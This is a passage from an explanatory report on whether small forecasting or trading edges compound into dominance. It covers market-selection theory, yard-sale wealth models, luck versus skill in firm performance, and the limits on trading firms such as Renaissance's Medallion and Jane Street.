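*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows that in a large class of economies with missing markets, traders can survive with beliefs that never approach the truth. Some of these survivors are both more impatient and more mistaken than their rivals, and their errors still affect prices.

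### Copying the price

Traders can also learn from each other through prices. If a price revealed everything the best-informed trader knew, that trader would have no advantage left. Prices usually reveal less, and the theory for that case is much less settled. Mailath and Sandroni (2000), in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, modelled traders who gather information in different ways and found that their chances of survival depend on the nature of the information. In 2008, Blume and Easley described the later version of that model as both a very elaborate example and the state of the art.

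Even crude copying can prevent a takeover. *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) studies traders who average their own opinion with the market's. Suppose the chance of heads is 60%, but one trader believes it is 55% and another believes it is 64%. If neither copies the market, the second trader ends up owning everything because 64% is slightly closer to the truth.

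Now suppose each trader gives equal weight to the price and to its own opinion. If either one owns nearly everything, the price is close to that trader's opinion, so the other bets as if the chance were about 59.5%, halfway between 55% and 64%. That is almost exactly right, so the smaller trader starts gaining. Neither can drive the other out, and over time the price is more accurate than either opinion.

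Copying can prevent a takeover only if the traders err in opposite directions. If one trader knows the true chance and the other always errs in the same direction, copying only slows the takeover. With the same half-and-half copying, a 55% trader facing someone who is exactly right ends up betting at about 57.5% once the accurate trader owns nearly everything. The 55% trader keeps losing, though at about a quarter of the rate it would without copying.

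### Dying before the edge pays

The theorem also assumes that traders live forever. If the 60% and 55% traders bet once a year, fifty years of betting would typically raise the accurate trader's share from 1% to just 1.3%.

Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, built a model in which people die and newcomers with random opinions replace them. People bet on a weekly signal of public confidence, whose true probability is the average opinion of everyone alive, but the market price gives more weight to the opinions of the rich. In a simulation with a million people over 300 years, the price was usually within 1% of the true probability but was sometimes wrong by more than 15%. The richest people at any time were those whose bold bets had paid off earlier, while "the smart agents die before they have had time to benefit".

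This result depends on two features of the model, neither of which applies everywhere. The true probability keeps changing, so someone who is right now may soon be wrong. Each newcomer also starts with the same amount of wealth, so heirs inherit nothing. But a company or family trust can outlive its founders and keep the capital, so the limit on its wealth is how long its judgement stays good.

### The case for restricting bets

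Economists usually regard missing markets as a flaw, because they prevent trades that both sides want. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* that restricting trade can be desirable when people disagree. Their example is a plan to renovate a pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York. Half the town supports it because they think it will bring crowds of tourists, and the other half because they think it won't. Everyone supports the plan, but half the town will be disappointed. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. A bet between two people who disagree is similar, since both expect to profit and at least one must be wrong.

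Blume and colleagues simulated an economy with two people whose incomes move in opposite directions, so they have a good reason to insure each other. Each gets the higher income half the time. One person knows this, but the other expects to get the lower income 55% of the time. With complete markets, the mistaken person's consumption fell on average from 0.493 to 0.432 of the total over 100 periods. By then, this person owed about three years' average income and still blamed the losses on bad luck. The overall harm was equivalent to a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption.

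When the two people could trade only a safe bond, the mistaken person's consumption rose on average from 0.492 to 0.526. The mistaken person was pessimistic and saved as a precaution, and the other had no way to exploit the error.

A regulator doesn't know whose beliefs are right, so Blume and colleagues looked for rules that would work well in the worst case. They let both people's beliefs and the true probability vary between 45% and 55%, and judged each rule by how the worse-off person fared. Letting people trade only the bond beat complete markets by the equivalent of 22.1% of consumption, and a borrowing limit of two years' income beat them by 20.0%. A small tax on trades also helped, but less. The best borrowing limit was 36% of a year's income. People who agreed about the odds would borrow 33%, so this limit leaves room for insurance but very little for speculation.

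These figures come from a toy economy, and Blume and colleagues say serious policy proposals would need a more realistic model. The results also depend heavily on judging rules by their worst case. When beliefs lay between 49% and 51% and the true chance was 50%, complete markets did better, because people lost more from poor insurance than they saved by not betting. The tight borrowing limit also made asset prices more volatile. Still, the simulations show that legal limits on borrowing can stop a small edge from growing into ownership of everything, without anyone having to identify who has it.

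### Firms and funds

Large financial markets come fairly close to the theorem's conditions. A fund that thinks a rival is wrong about French bonds can take the other side of the trade, and it can make thousands of such trades a year. But much of the world's wealth is never bet this way. Index investors don't trade on their opinions, and most households' future income is mostly wages, which they can't bet. A fund with perfect judgement could therefore ruin every active trader who kept betting against it and still own a modest share of the world's wealth.

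Ordinary firms are much further from these conditions. A carmaker that correctly expects a rival's new model to flop usually has no good way to bet on that. It can make a better car and win some of the rival's customers, but it doesn't collect the money the rival wasted on the factory for that model. Shareholders can also keep a badly run firm alive for years if they share its managers' mistaken beliefs. Friedman himself acknowledged that outside resources could keep such a firm going.

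Economic theory also doesn't predict that the most efficient firms will always win. Blume and Easley's 2007 article reviews models in which firms grow by reinvesting their profits. If prices stay fixed, the firms that maximize profit grow fastest and take over. But as firms grow, prices change, and so does the ranking of firms by profitability. In some of these models, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

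Managing a firm in its owners' interest can even make it less likely to survive. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends will almost certainly fail eventually. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, and sooner or later a run of losses exhausts any fixed reserve. Firms that hold back more of their earnings can survive indefinitely, but they serve their owners less well. In the coin market, Renaissance's policy of paying out the Medallion fund's profits would count as extreme impatience.

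## Could the same concentration arise from luck alone?

Even if markets move wealth to the most accurate forecasters, great wealth is not proof of good judgement, because wealth can become just as concentrated when nobody decides better than anyone else. The simplest demonstration is a coin-tossing game called the yard-sale model.

### A fair coin with one winner

The physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed the model in 2002. In it, two people trade, and if one overpays, some wealth passes to the other. A fair coin flip determines who gains. The amount transferred is a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth, because people seldom stake everything they own on one deal.

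Suppose Ann and Ben start with $100 each, the fraction is 20%, and they take turns winning.

| Round | Winner | Amount | Ann has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | $20.00 | $80.00 | $120.00 |
| 2 | Ann | $16.00 | $96.00 | $104.00 |
| 3 | Ben | $19.20 | $76.80 | $123.20 |
| 4 | Ann | $15.36 | $92.16 | $107.84 |

Each has won twice, but Ann is down $7.84. A gain doesn't undo a loss of the same percentage, so every loss followed by a win leaves her with 96% of what she had. If they keep taking turns winning until they have played 100 rounds, Ann ends with $13 and Ben with $187, although each has won 50 times.

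Under Kelly's rule, Ann should stake nothing because she has no edge, but she stakes 20% of her wealth on each toss. Her wealth typically halves every 34 rounds, and she would need to win 55% of the tosses to maintain it. Ben risks the same dollar amount as Ann, but it is a shrinking fraction of his wealth, so he can survive a longer run of losses.

Ann could still win several tosses in a row and overtake Ben, who would then be the one losing ground. With any number of players, one of them eventually owns everything. Börgers and Greengard (2023) note in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* that a player's chance of winning everything equals the player's starting share, so someone who starts with 1% of the wealth has a 1% chance. Staking a smaller fraction doesn't change those odds.

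The proof that someone must win uses the sum of the squares of each person's share of total wealth. Competition authorities use the same sum, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure market concentration. It equals 1 if one person owns everything and is smaller otherwise. When a share is equally likely to rise or fall by *w*, its square rises by *w*² on average, so each trade between two people raises the sum by an average of 2*w*². Since the sum can't exceed 1, the stakes must shrink towards zero. Each stake is a fraction of the poorer person's wealth, so in every pair that keeps trading, the poorer person's wealth must also shrink towards zero.

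This can take a very long time when the stakes are small. With stakes of 1% instead of 20%, Ann's wealth would halve about every 14,000 rounds, or every 38 years at one trade a day.

### When the rich also get better odds

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, added two opposing forces to the game. One tilts the coin towards the richer player, by an amount proportional to the difference in wealth. Real economies have many such tilts, such as the higher mortgage rates that poorer borrowers often pay. The other force is redistribution, in which everyone pays the same percentage of their wealth into a pool that is then divided equally among them.

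If the coin is fair, any redistribution at all, however small, prevents one player from ending up with everything. If the coin favours the rich, the outcome depends on which force is stronger. Let *ζ* be the strength of the bias, measured as the yearly rate at which it would make a leading fortune grow while that fortune was still a small part of the total. Let *τ* be the yearly rate of redistribution. In a very large population, the richest player's final share is

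zero if *ζ* ≤ *τ*, and 1 − *τ*/*ζ* if *ζ* > *τ*.

With a bias of 3% a year and redistribution of 2%, one player ends up with a third of all wealth, an outcome called partial oligarchy. If redistribution falls to 1%, that player's share rises to two-thirds. If it rises to 3%, nobody holds a noticeable share.

The path to that final share follows an equation from Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*. If *c* is the leading player's share, it changes each year by

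*c* × [*ζ*(1 − *c*) − *τ*].

Without redistribution, the leader's odds grow as they would under a permanent growth gap of *ζ*. At a bias of 3%, the leader's share rises from 1% to 30% in about 125 years. With redistribution of 2%, the same rise takes about 570 years.

When a small edge grows with wealth, perhaps because a richer firm can buy better data and hire better analysts, the outcome depends on how large the edge is relative to redistribution. With an edge of 0.1% a year and redistribution of 0.05%, one player eventually owns half of all wealth, though getting most of the way there would take more than 10,000 years. An edge of 3% a year produces no oligarchy if redistribution is also 3%.

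The eventual winner also needs no special ability at the start. A few lucky tosses make someone richer, and the wealth then improves their odds. An observer who examined the winner's later decisions would find a real edge, but could easily think the edge had created the wealth, when the wealth had created the edge.

The outcome also depends on the form of the advantage. Boghosian and colleagues contrast their model with one from 2007, in which the richer player gets the same extra chance of winning whether the gap is a dollar or a billion dollars. In the 2007 model, an economy that crosses the threshold goes straight to one player owning everything. Wagner (2025), in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, found that when the rich gain additional advantages, the starting distribution can determine how wealth develops, so an early lucky lead could be permanent.

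### How far to trust a coin-toss economy

Polk and Boghosian (2020) report in *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* that a version of the model that allows debt matches the US wealth distribution from 1989 to 2016 with an average error of at most 0.16%. They also report that all fourteen European countries they examined were close to the threshold, where small changes in redistribution can greatly change the largest fortunes.

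A close match to the overall distribution doesn't show that the fortunes arose this way, since other processes can produce similar curves. Data on the very rich are also weak. The US household survey leaves out the wealth of anyone with more than $100 million, so the fit relies on the *Forbes* list for the largest fortunes. A better test would compare the model's rules with actual transactions, but Wagner points out that researchers have seldom been able to get transaction data.

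The basic game leaves out production, so one person can gain only what another loses. Most real trade benefits both sides, and many large fortunes come from companies that made something new. In *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, Greenberg and Gao (2023) review this family of models and argue that they need a more explicit account of how an economy works before they can explain much more. The yard-sale model is better read as a proof that extreme concentration doesn't require skill than as an estimate of how much concentration luck has caused.

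The game also lets anyone trade with anyone. *Local wealth condensation for yard-sale models with wealth-dependent biases* (Börgers and Greengard, 2024) allows only certain pairs to trade and proves that wealth then concentrates locally, meaning that some people get rich while all their trading partners go broke. If people sit in a ring and trade only with their two neighbours, rich and poor can alternate, so as many as half could stay rich. *Study of the Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution* (Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti, 2025) simulates random networks with both bias and redistribution. It finds the same threshold, but the concentration above it is again local.

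Business has some of this structure. A supermarket chain that beats every other grocer in the country takes nothing from the shipping lines, so luck could produce a dominant firm in each of many industries without anyone owning everything. Local fortunes may still merge, though. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Scaling in local to global condensation of wealth on sparse networks*, found that inequality stopped growing once the local rich had ruined their neighbours, then grew again because occasional redistribution let their fortunes move through the network and combine.

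### Firms that grow at random

A similar argument applies to firms. In 1931, the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth is random and doesn't depend on its size, now known as Gibrat's law. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, a review of such models, gives the example of a firm that is equally likely to grow or shrink by 50% in any year. One good year and one bad year leave it 25% smaller, for the same reason that Ann loses ground. Most firms therefore stay small, while a few with long runs of good years become enormous.

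Suppose a large number of firms start at the same size, and each firm's growth varies by about 20% a year purely by chance.

| Years | Share of sales held by the largest 1% of firms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 69% |

Now suppose 1% of the firms have an edge that adds 2 percentage points a year to their growth. After 50 years, a firm with the edge is about five times as likely as a firm without it to be among the largest 1%. Even so, about 95% of the largest firms have no edge, because 99% of all firms lack one. It would take 400 years for the edge to add as much growth as luck two standard deviations above average would add over the same period.

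Gibrat's law is only partly right. According to *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, average growth is unrelated to size, and systematic factors explain little of the variation between firms. But extreme growth rates are much more common than many small, independent shocks would produce, and large firms' growth varies less than small firms' does. Steadier growth among the largest firms would slow the concentration shown in the table.

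Luck often doesn't even out over time, which weakens the case for treating persistently high profits as better evidence of skill than size. *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Denrell, 2004) showed why. If a firm's resources follow a random walk, they change by a random amount each year and the changes add up, so a lucky firm keeps its gains until bad luck removes them.

If the relative position of two identical firms follows such a walk for ten years, there is a 35% chance that the same firm leads in all ten years and only a 6% chance that each leads in five. If a fresh coin toss decided the leader each year, the chance of one firm leading throughout would be 0.2%. An analyst who used the coin-toss benchmark would be nearly certain that a firm that led for all ten years was better managed, and could easily be wrong.

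Denrell also modelled competing firms whose costs follow random walks, and found that their profits could be substantially persistent. The leader in that model has a real advantage by then, because its costs are lower than its rivals'. But its profits aren't evidence that it was any better to begin with, or that its managers will make better choices next time.

### How long must a firm excel?

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, built a stricter benchmark from the records of US companies between 1965 and 2008. They ranked firms by return on assets (profit relative to what the firm owns) and by Tobin's *q* (market value relative to the cost of the firm's assets). They then asked how many long runs of high rankings would appear if a firm's rank each year depended only on its rank the year before, with the same probabilities for every firm.

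The number of firms that luck alone would repeatedly place near the top depends heavily on how much rankings persist from year to year. Suppose 1,000 equally good firms each have an 11-year record. If every year's ranking is an independent draw, about 3 of them will reach the top tenth in five or more years. If a firm in the top tenth has an even chance of staying there the next year, about 41 will. The post *Lucky or Good?* (2010) describes an earlier version of the study, which looked closely at 865 firms with at least 11 years of data. After adjustments for industry, size and other factors, 45 of them had reached the top tenth five or more times. That count would be very surprising if each year's ranking were independent, but much less so if firms had an even chance of staying in the top tenth.

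Henderson and colleagues found more sustained high performers than their chance process would generate, so luck of this kind doesn't explain them all. But the process produced enough false positives to fool many observers, so the researchers concluded that identifying truly superior firms requires a particularly demanding standard. Raynor and Ahmed later searched a database of more than 25,000 companies covering 45 years and identified 344, or at most 1.4%, as statistically exceptional. According to Consulting Magazine's *The Three Rules How Exceptional Companies Think* (2013), the group includes McDonald's, IBM and Microsoft, and more than five years of research failed to find a consistent pattern of behaviour in it until Raynor and Ahmed changed their approach.

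*Good, great, or lucky?* (Polson and Scott, 2010) found an even lower figure using data on 53,038 companies in 93 countries. The study compared each firm with similar ones, accounted for the tendency of good years to follow good years, and corrected for the number of firms tested. The last correction matters because one remarkable record among tens of thousands is unsurprising, as with Bill Miller's winning run. If each year counted as independent evidence, at most 1,076 firms would show moderately strong signs of superior performance lasting ten years or more. After accounting for the dependence between years, the best estimate was 262 firms, or 0.5%.

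These studies can't show that the other 99.5% had no edge. The average company in Polson and Scott's data had only about 12 years of records, far too few to detect an advantage of the size Mercer described. A firm that grew slightly faster than its rivals because it made slightly better decisions would almost certainly have failed the test.

### Judging decisions instead of fortunes

Ben's record of 50 wins in 100 tosses gives no sign of skill, even though his $187 looks like the result of it. Examining many separate decisions is usually a better way to find out whether an actor has a reliable edge than looking at its wealth or market share, which may reflect a few early successes. The actor should also be compared with rivals of similar size and resources. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, argue that anyone inferring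 ability from a long run of success has to allow for how much earlier success made later success easier.

The decisions should also be out of sample, meaning they were not used to pick out the actor or strategy as promising. If 1,000 people take a coin-flipping test that 5% pass by luck, about 50 will pass, and only about two or three of them will pass again with new tosses. Linnainmaa and Roberts, who study why some shares earn higher returns than others, cite a count of 314 factors that researchers had proposed as explanations. They warn that repeatedly searching the same data distorts the results so badly that even a correct model would be expected to fail a test on those data, and they recommend testing on data from outside the original sample.

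Someone who is right 50.75% of the time needs about 27,000 new, independent decisions to have an 80% chance of passing that 5% test. A busy trading firm can make that many, but few companies have nearly that many comparable lawsuits, so in fields like litigation researchers have to pool the cases of many similar parties.

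## What happened to trading firms that had small, reliable edges?

A fast trading firm can make 27,000 decisions in less than a day, find out soon afterwards what each one earned, and put the profit into the next trade. Few other businesses come so close to the conditions under which a small edge should compound. If such edges lead to dominance anywhere, the clearest cases should be in finance.

### Medallion got rich but stayed small

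Renaissance's Medallion fund averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year on that measure, Whyte reports. In Zuckerman's history, the average after fees is 39%. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, calculated that $100 left in the fund for all 31 years would have grown to $398.7 million before fees. That is a compound rate of 63.3% a year, slightly below the simple average because returns varied from year to year. The same $100 in the US stock market would have grown to $1,910.

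Nobody could have earned the $398.7 million, though. Renaissance charges Medallion's investors 5% of assets and then 44% of the remaining profit, according to Rekenthaler (2017), in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*. More importantly, it doesn't let the money pile up. Having closed the fund to new outside money, Renaissance cashed out the remaining outsiders in 2006. From 2010 to 2018 Medallion returned more than 29% after fees every year. At 29%, $10 billion would grow to about $99 billion over those nine years, but Medallion stayed at around $10 billion throughout, because Renaissance paid out the profits. (Rekenthaler gives a size of only $3.5 billion, so the outside estimates disagree, but neither is anywhere near $99 billion.)

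So for at least those nine years, the most successful edge on record produced additive gains. Several billion dollars a year is a huge income for a few hundred people, but they have to invest it somewhere else, where, as Rekenthaler points out, it will probably do much worse than in Medallion.

Renaissance's larger funds, which accept outside investors, give some idea of how much worse Medallion might do with more money. In 2018 they gained 8.5% and 3.2%, while Medallion gained 76%. In 2016 the gap was much narrower, at 21.5% and 10.7% against 25%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger funds follow different strategies. But Renaissance has good reason to use its best ideas wherever they will work, so it evidently hasn't found a way to run Medallion's strategy with several times the money.

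Medallion's percentage return also makes its edge look larger than it is. Zuckerman told Whyte that people overlook the fund's "ample and cheap leverage." The fund borrows a lot to trade, so a 66% return on its own capital can come from a much smaller return on its positions. A hedge fund consultant who reviewed Cornell's paper called this kind of trading a technology business that needs some capital, but not a lot. If so, a very high return on capital is a poor guide to how much more capital the business could use.

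### Why a bigger trade can earn less

The most likely reason for Medallion's size limit is *market impact*, the tendency of a trader's own orders to move the price against the trader. Someone can buy a few shares at the going price, but buying a million uses up the cheapest offers, so the rest cost more.

Suppose a trader has an edge of *e* per dollar traded, and impact costs *k*√*Q* per dollar when the trader trades *Q* dollars. Total profit is then

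*eQ* − *kQ*^(3/2).

Profit peaks when one more dollar of trading adds nothing to it, which happens when *e* = (3/2)*k*√*Q*. The impact cost, *k*√*Q*, is then two-thirds of *e*, so a trader who picks the most profitable size keeps one-third of the edge.

Take an edge of 30 cents per $100, with an impact cost of 10 cents per $100 on a $1 million trade.

| Size of trade | Impact cost per $100 | Profit left per $100 | Total profit |
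|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 cents | 20 cents | $2,000 |
| $2 million | 14 cents | 16 cents | $3,170 |
| $4 million | 20 cents | 10 cents | $4,000 |
| $6 million | 24 cents | 6 cents | $3,300 |
| $9 million | 30 cents | nothing | nothing |

The trader's forecast is equally good in every row. At $9 million the trader makes nothing from it, and above that the trader loses money by trading on it.

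The square-root relationship between order size and price movement is a surprisingly consistent empirical regularity. As a rule of thumb, an order for 1% of a share's daily volume moves its price by about a tenth of a normal day's fluctuation, and an order for 4% moves it by about two-tenths. Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa tested the pattern on eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange data and found an exponent of about 0.49, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root.

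In the formula, the best size grows with the square of the edge, and the profit at that size grows with its cube. A trader whose edge is 10% larger than a competitor's can therefore earn about 33% more, and one whose edge is twice as large can earn eight times as much. Limited capacity stops an edge from compounding, but the best trader can still earn much more than the second best.

The limit also applies to each trade separately. Quadrupling the $4 million trade would be ruinous, but finding three more trades like it in other shares would quadruple the profit. A firm that already trades as much as it profitably can in one market can keep growing only by expanding into others, which is slower than reinvesting because somebody has to discover each new opportunity.

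In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Jonathan Berk and Richard Green modeled how limited capacity affects funds that take outside money. In their model, investors move money to managers who seem skilled based on their records, and each inflow makes the fund's trades less profitable. Investors keep adding money until they expect the fund to return no more, after fees, than an index fund.

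In the table's example, a manager who charges 10 cents per $100 will attract $4 million. At that size the edge earns just enough to pay the fee, so the manager collects the whole $4,000 and the investors get nothing extra. The fund's returns look average even though the manager is as skilled as ever. So when a star fund's returns revert to the mean, you can't tell from the returns alone whether its record was luck, as Bill Miller's may have been, or its edge is intact but spread over too much money.

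In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), Berk and Jules van Binsbergen therefore measured skill in dollars taken from the market instead of percentage returns. They found that the average fund took about $3.2 million a year, and that differences between managers lasted up to ten years. This is decent evidence that reliable edges exist outside Renaissance and that the money they make goes mostly to managers' salaries.

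Researchers still disagree about how much size hurts an individual fund. In *Scale and Skill in Active Management* (2015), Ľuboš Pástor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor found only weak evidence that a fund does worse as it grows. They found much stronger evidence that every fund has more trouble beating the market when the industry as a whole manages more money. They also found that managers had become more skilled over time without earning better returns, because their competitors had improved too.

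### Signals that fade

Price impact limits an edge even if nobody else knows about it, and the edge itself shrinks once others do. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this shrinkage in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), using 97 characteristics that academics had reported as predictors of share returns. They compared the returns from trading on each characteristic during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

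Between the end of the original data and publication, the signals earned 26% less than they had in the original studies, and after publication they earned 58% less. The first drop is an upper limit on how much of the original result was a statistical fluke, because nobody had read the papers yet. McLean and Pontiff attribute the 32-percentage-point difference between the two drops to investors who learned about the signals and traded on them. A signal that earned 1% a month in the original study would earn about 0.42% a month after publication.

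After accounting for trading costs and the effect of modern trading technology, Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov estimated in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (2023) that the average of 204 published signals could now be expected to earn 0.04% a month, or about half a percent a year. In *Anomalies across the Globe* (2020), Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 241 signals in 39 countries and found that returns reliably declined after publication only in the United States. Copying seems to erode an edge only when enough well-funded traders do it.

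Published signals are also the most exposed to copying, so these numbers probably overstate how fast a secret signal decays. Campbell Harvey told Whyte that Medallion's good ideas have lasted because people stay at the firm, and they stay because it is so profitable. Most hedge funds constantly lose staff, who take the ideas with them. Harvey still expects others to work out Renaissance's algorithms eventually.

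A firm can lose an edge when its traders leave. In 2024, the New York trading firm Jane Street sued two traders who had left for Millennium Management, a large hedge fund, and accused them of taking a secret strategy with them. Court proceedings revealed that the strategy traded Indian options and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. Jane Street said its profits from the strategy fell by about half soon after Millennium started trading. The defendants denied taking anything secret, and the parties settled that December. Jane Street was seeking damages, so its account of the cause deserves some caution. Still, the reported drop took only weeks, and an edge would have to last for decades to turn a 1% share into a 50% share.

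Simple trading strategies become less profitable even when nobody leaks them. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a strategy that each day buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells those that did best, on the theory that prices overshoot. Its average daily return before costs would have fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, halving about every three and a half years.

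### August 2007

Funds that traded this way could make up for thinner margins by borrowing more. If a strategy earned half of what it used to, a fund could double its positions and report the same return. Many funds did this, and many of them held similar shares because they had found similar signals.

In the week of August 6, 2007, some of the best-known quantitative funds lost money at a rate that was practically impossible according to their models, while the overall stock market barely moved. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost about 30% that week, and the bank and a few outside investors put in $3 billion to steady it.

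Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. A fund running the strategy with $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for every dollar of its own would have lost about a quarter of its capital in the first three days. It would have made most of that back on Friday, unless its lenders had forced it to close its positions on Thursday night.

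Khandani and Lo's explanation is that one or more large funds had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgages, and closed out a portfolio much like those of other quantitative funds. This pushed down the shares those funds owned and pushed up the ones they had bet against. The other funds then lost money and cut their own positions, which made the losses worse. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' books, so they inferred this from the pattern of returns. The quick rebound fits this explanation well, because forced selling moves prices only until the selling stops.

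These bets failed together because the same funds owned the shares and sold them at the same time, even when the companies were as unrelated as a paint maker and a cinema chain. The correlation appeared only once the selling began, so nobody could have seen it in the price history. A manager who had measured past correlations carefully and sized every position by Kelly's rule would still have been badly overexposed.

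By Zuckerman's account, Medallion also lost money, around $1 billion within days, and James Simons overrode the model to reduce the fund's positions. Medallion then recovered and finished the year with one of its best returns. Renaissance kept its edge, but it relied on human judgement and spare capital to survive the losses.

### Faster by a millionth of a second

Other firms responded to shrinking margins by getting faster. When the price of a share changes in one place, out-of-date offers remain elsewhere for an instant, and the first trader to reach them takes the profit. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2019), Matthew Baron, Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found that speed relative to competitors explained large differences in profit among high-frequency traders on the Swedish stock market. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after upgrading their connection to the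 exchange earned more.

When traders race for the same trade, a tiny speed advantage earns a disproportionate reward, because the second-fastest trader gets nothing, however close it came.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, uses the London Stock Exchange's record of failed orders to identify the losers of trading races as well as the winners. It reports about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, Britain's main index of large companies. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 20% of trading volume. The top six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses, so a small group dominated the races, but its members often lost to each other.

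Winning a race earns about half the smallest amount by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these winnings total around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

Getting faster doesn't make that prize grow. Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim had earlier examined price gaps between a stock index future in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. A typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 thousandths by 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. A firm that was fast enough to win in 2005 and then stopped investing would have won almost nothing in 2011. The winners spent much of their earnings on cables, microwave towers and engineers to keep their place.

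### Three firms that did grow

The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Trading edges can absorb only so much money, spread to competitors, weaken over time and fail at the same time as one another, and their owners get rich without taking over. The strongest evidence on the other side is what a handful of trading firms have done since about 2020, especially in the last two years.

Whyte's consultant had suggested judging Medallion against firms such as Hudson River Trading, which trades by algorithm and accounted for 5% of US share trading in 2014. Hudson River made about $12.3 billion in trading revenue in 2025, Anirban Sen of Reuters reported in April 2026. Citadel Securities made $12.2 billion, and Jane Street made $39.6 billion. Jane Street, which has 3,500 employees, earned more from trading that year than any Wall Street bank, including JPMorgan Chase, which made $35.8 billion.

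| Firm | 2025 revenue | 2026 revenue so far reported |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | more than $40 billion by the end of July, after a $15 billion loss that month |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | more than $15 billion by the end of September |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion in the second quarter alone |

The 2026 figures for Jane Street come from IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026), and Hudson River's from Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. The latest figure for Citadel Securities comes from *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026) in 星島日報, a Chinese-language American newspaper. These firms are private, so the press gets nearly all such numbers from unnamed insiders or documents for lenders. The figures are also revenues, not all of which the firms could reinvest. Jane Street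 paid its staff $9.38 billion in 2025, according to Quartz.

Much of this business consists of small edges. Jane Street is a *market maker*, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell and earns a small amount on each trade. In 2024 it traded an average of $2.4 trillion of shares a month, including more than 10% of the North American market, according to Global Trading's *Jane Street took 10% of of US equity market in 2024*. Its revenue that year was $20.5 billion. Even if all of that had come from shares, it would be about 7 cents for every $100 traded, and a good deal of it came from bonds and options.

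Unlike Medallion, these firms have also kept finding room to grow. Jane Street began by trading American certificates for foreign shares, then expanded into exchange-traded funds, bonds, options, currencies and commodities. It had to add markets to keep growing, because larger trades in any one market move prices further against the trader. It takes no outside capital, so investors can't withdraw money after a bad month, and it can hold positions until they pay off.

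The three firms together made about $64 billion in 2025. All non-bank trading firms made $114 billion, according to figures from the research company Crisil Coalition Greenwich in Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, the three firms made about 56% of that total, and Jane Street alone made about 35%. Banks made another $260.7 billion, so Jane Street's share of the combined total was roughly a tenth.

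Trading firms' revenue rose 45% in 2025 while the banks' rose 13%, which raised the firms' share of the combined total from about 25% to 30%. If both kept growing at those rates, the firms would have 90% of the total in about twelve years.

There are good reasons to doubt that these firms' recent growth will last. Market makers do best when prices swing, and prices swung a lot in 2025 and 2026. Citadel Securities made a record $7.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, then $3.4 billion in the third. Crisil says it is unclear whether the recent revenues are a lasting shift or a peak. Some of the firms' growth also came from regulation rather than better decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators restricted the risks that banks could take, and specialist firms took over business that banks had to give up. Different rules could return some of it to the banks.

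### How much came from small edges?

A trading firm can make money by earning 7 cents per $100 on millions of trades, or by buying a large stake in something that then doubles in value. Revenue figures combine the two, but only the first is evidence about whether small, reliable edges compound.

Crisil's breakdown of non-bank trading firms' 2025 revenue suggests that large holdings matter a lot. The firms made $30.2 billion from market-making, up 20%, and $84.3 billion from trading and investing with their own money, up almost 60%. By my arithmetic, their own bets produced about six-sevenths of the year's revenue growth. That share overstates the role of large holdings, because the category also includes many quick, tiny trades.

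No public source gives the split for Jane Street. Its 2025 revenue includes gains on long-term investments, and Sen reports that a rise in the value of its stakes in private start-ups, including the AI company Anthropic, boosted profits. It also runs what Sen calls a hedge-fund-like operation, which holds positions for weeks or months. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, Jane Street's closest competitor, grew by 25% in 2025. As a crude comparison, Jane Street would have made about $26 billion if it had grown at that rate, $14 billion less than it did. Investment gains could account for much of the difference, but so could a better year at trading.

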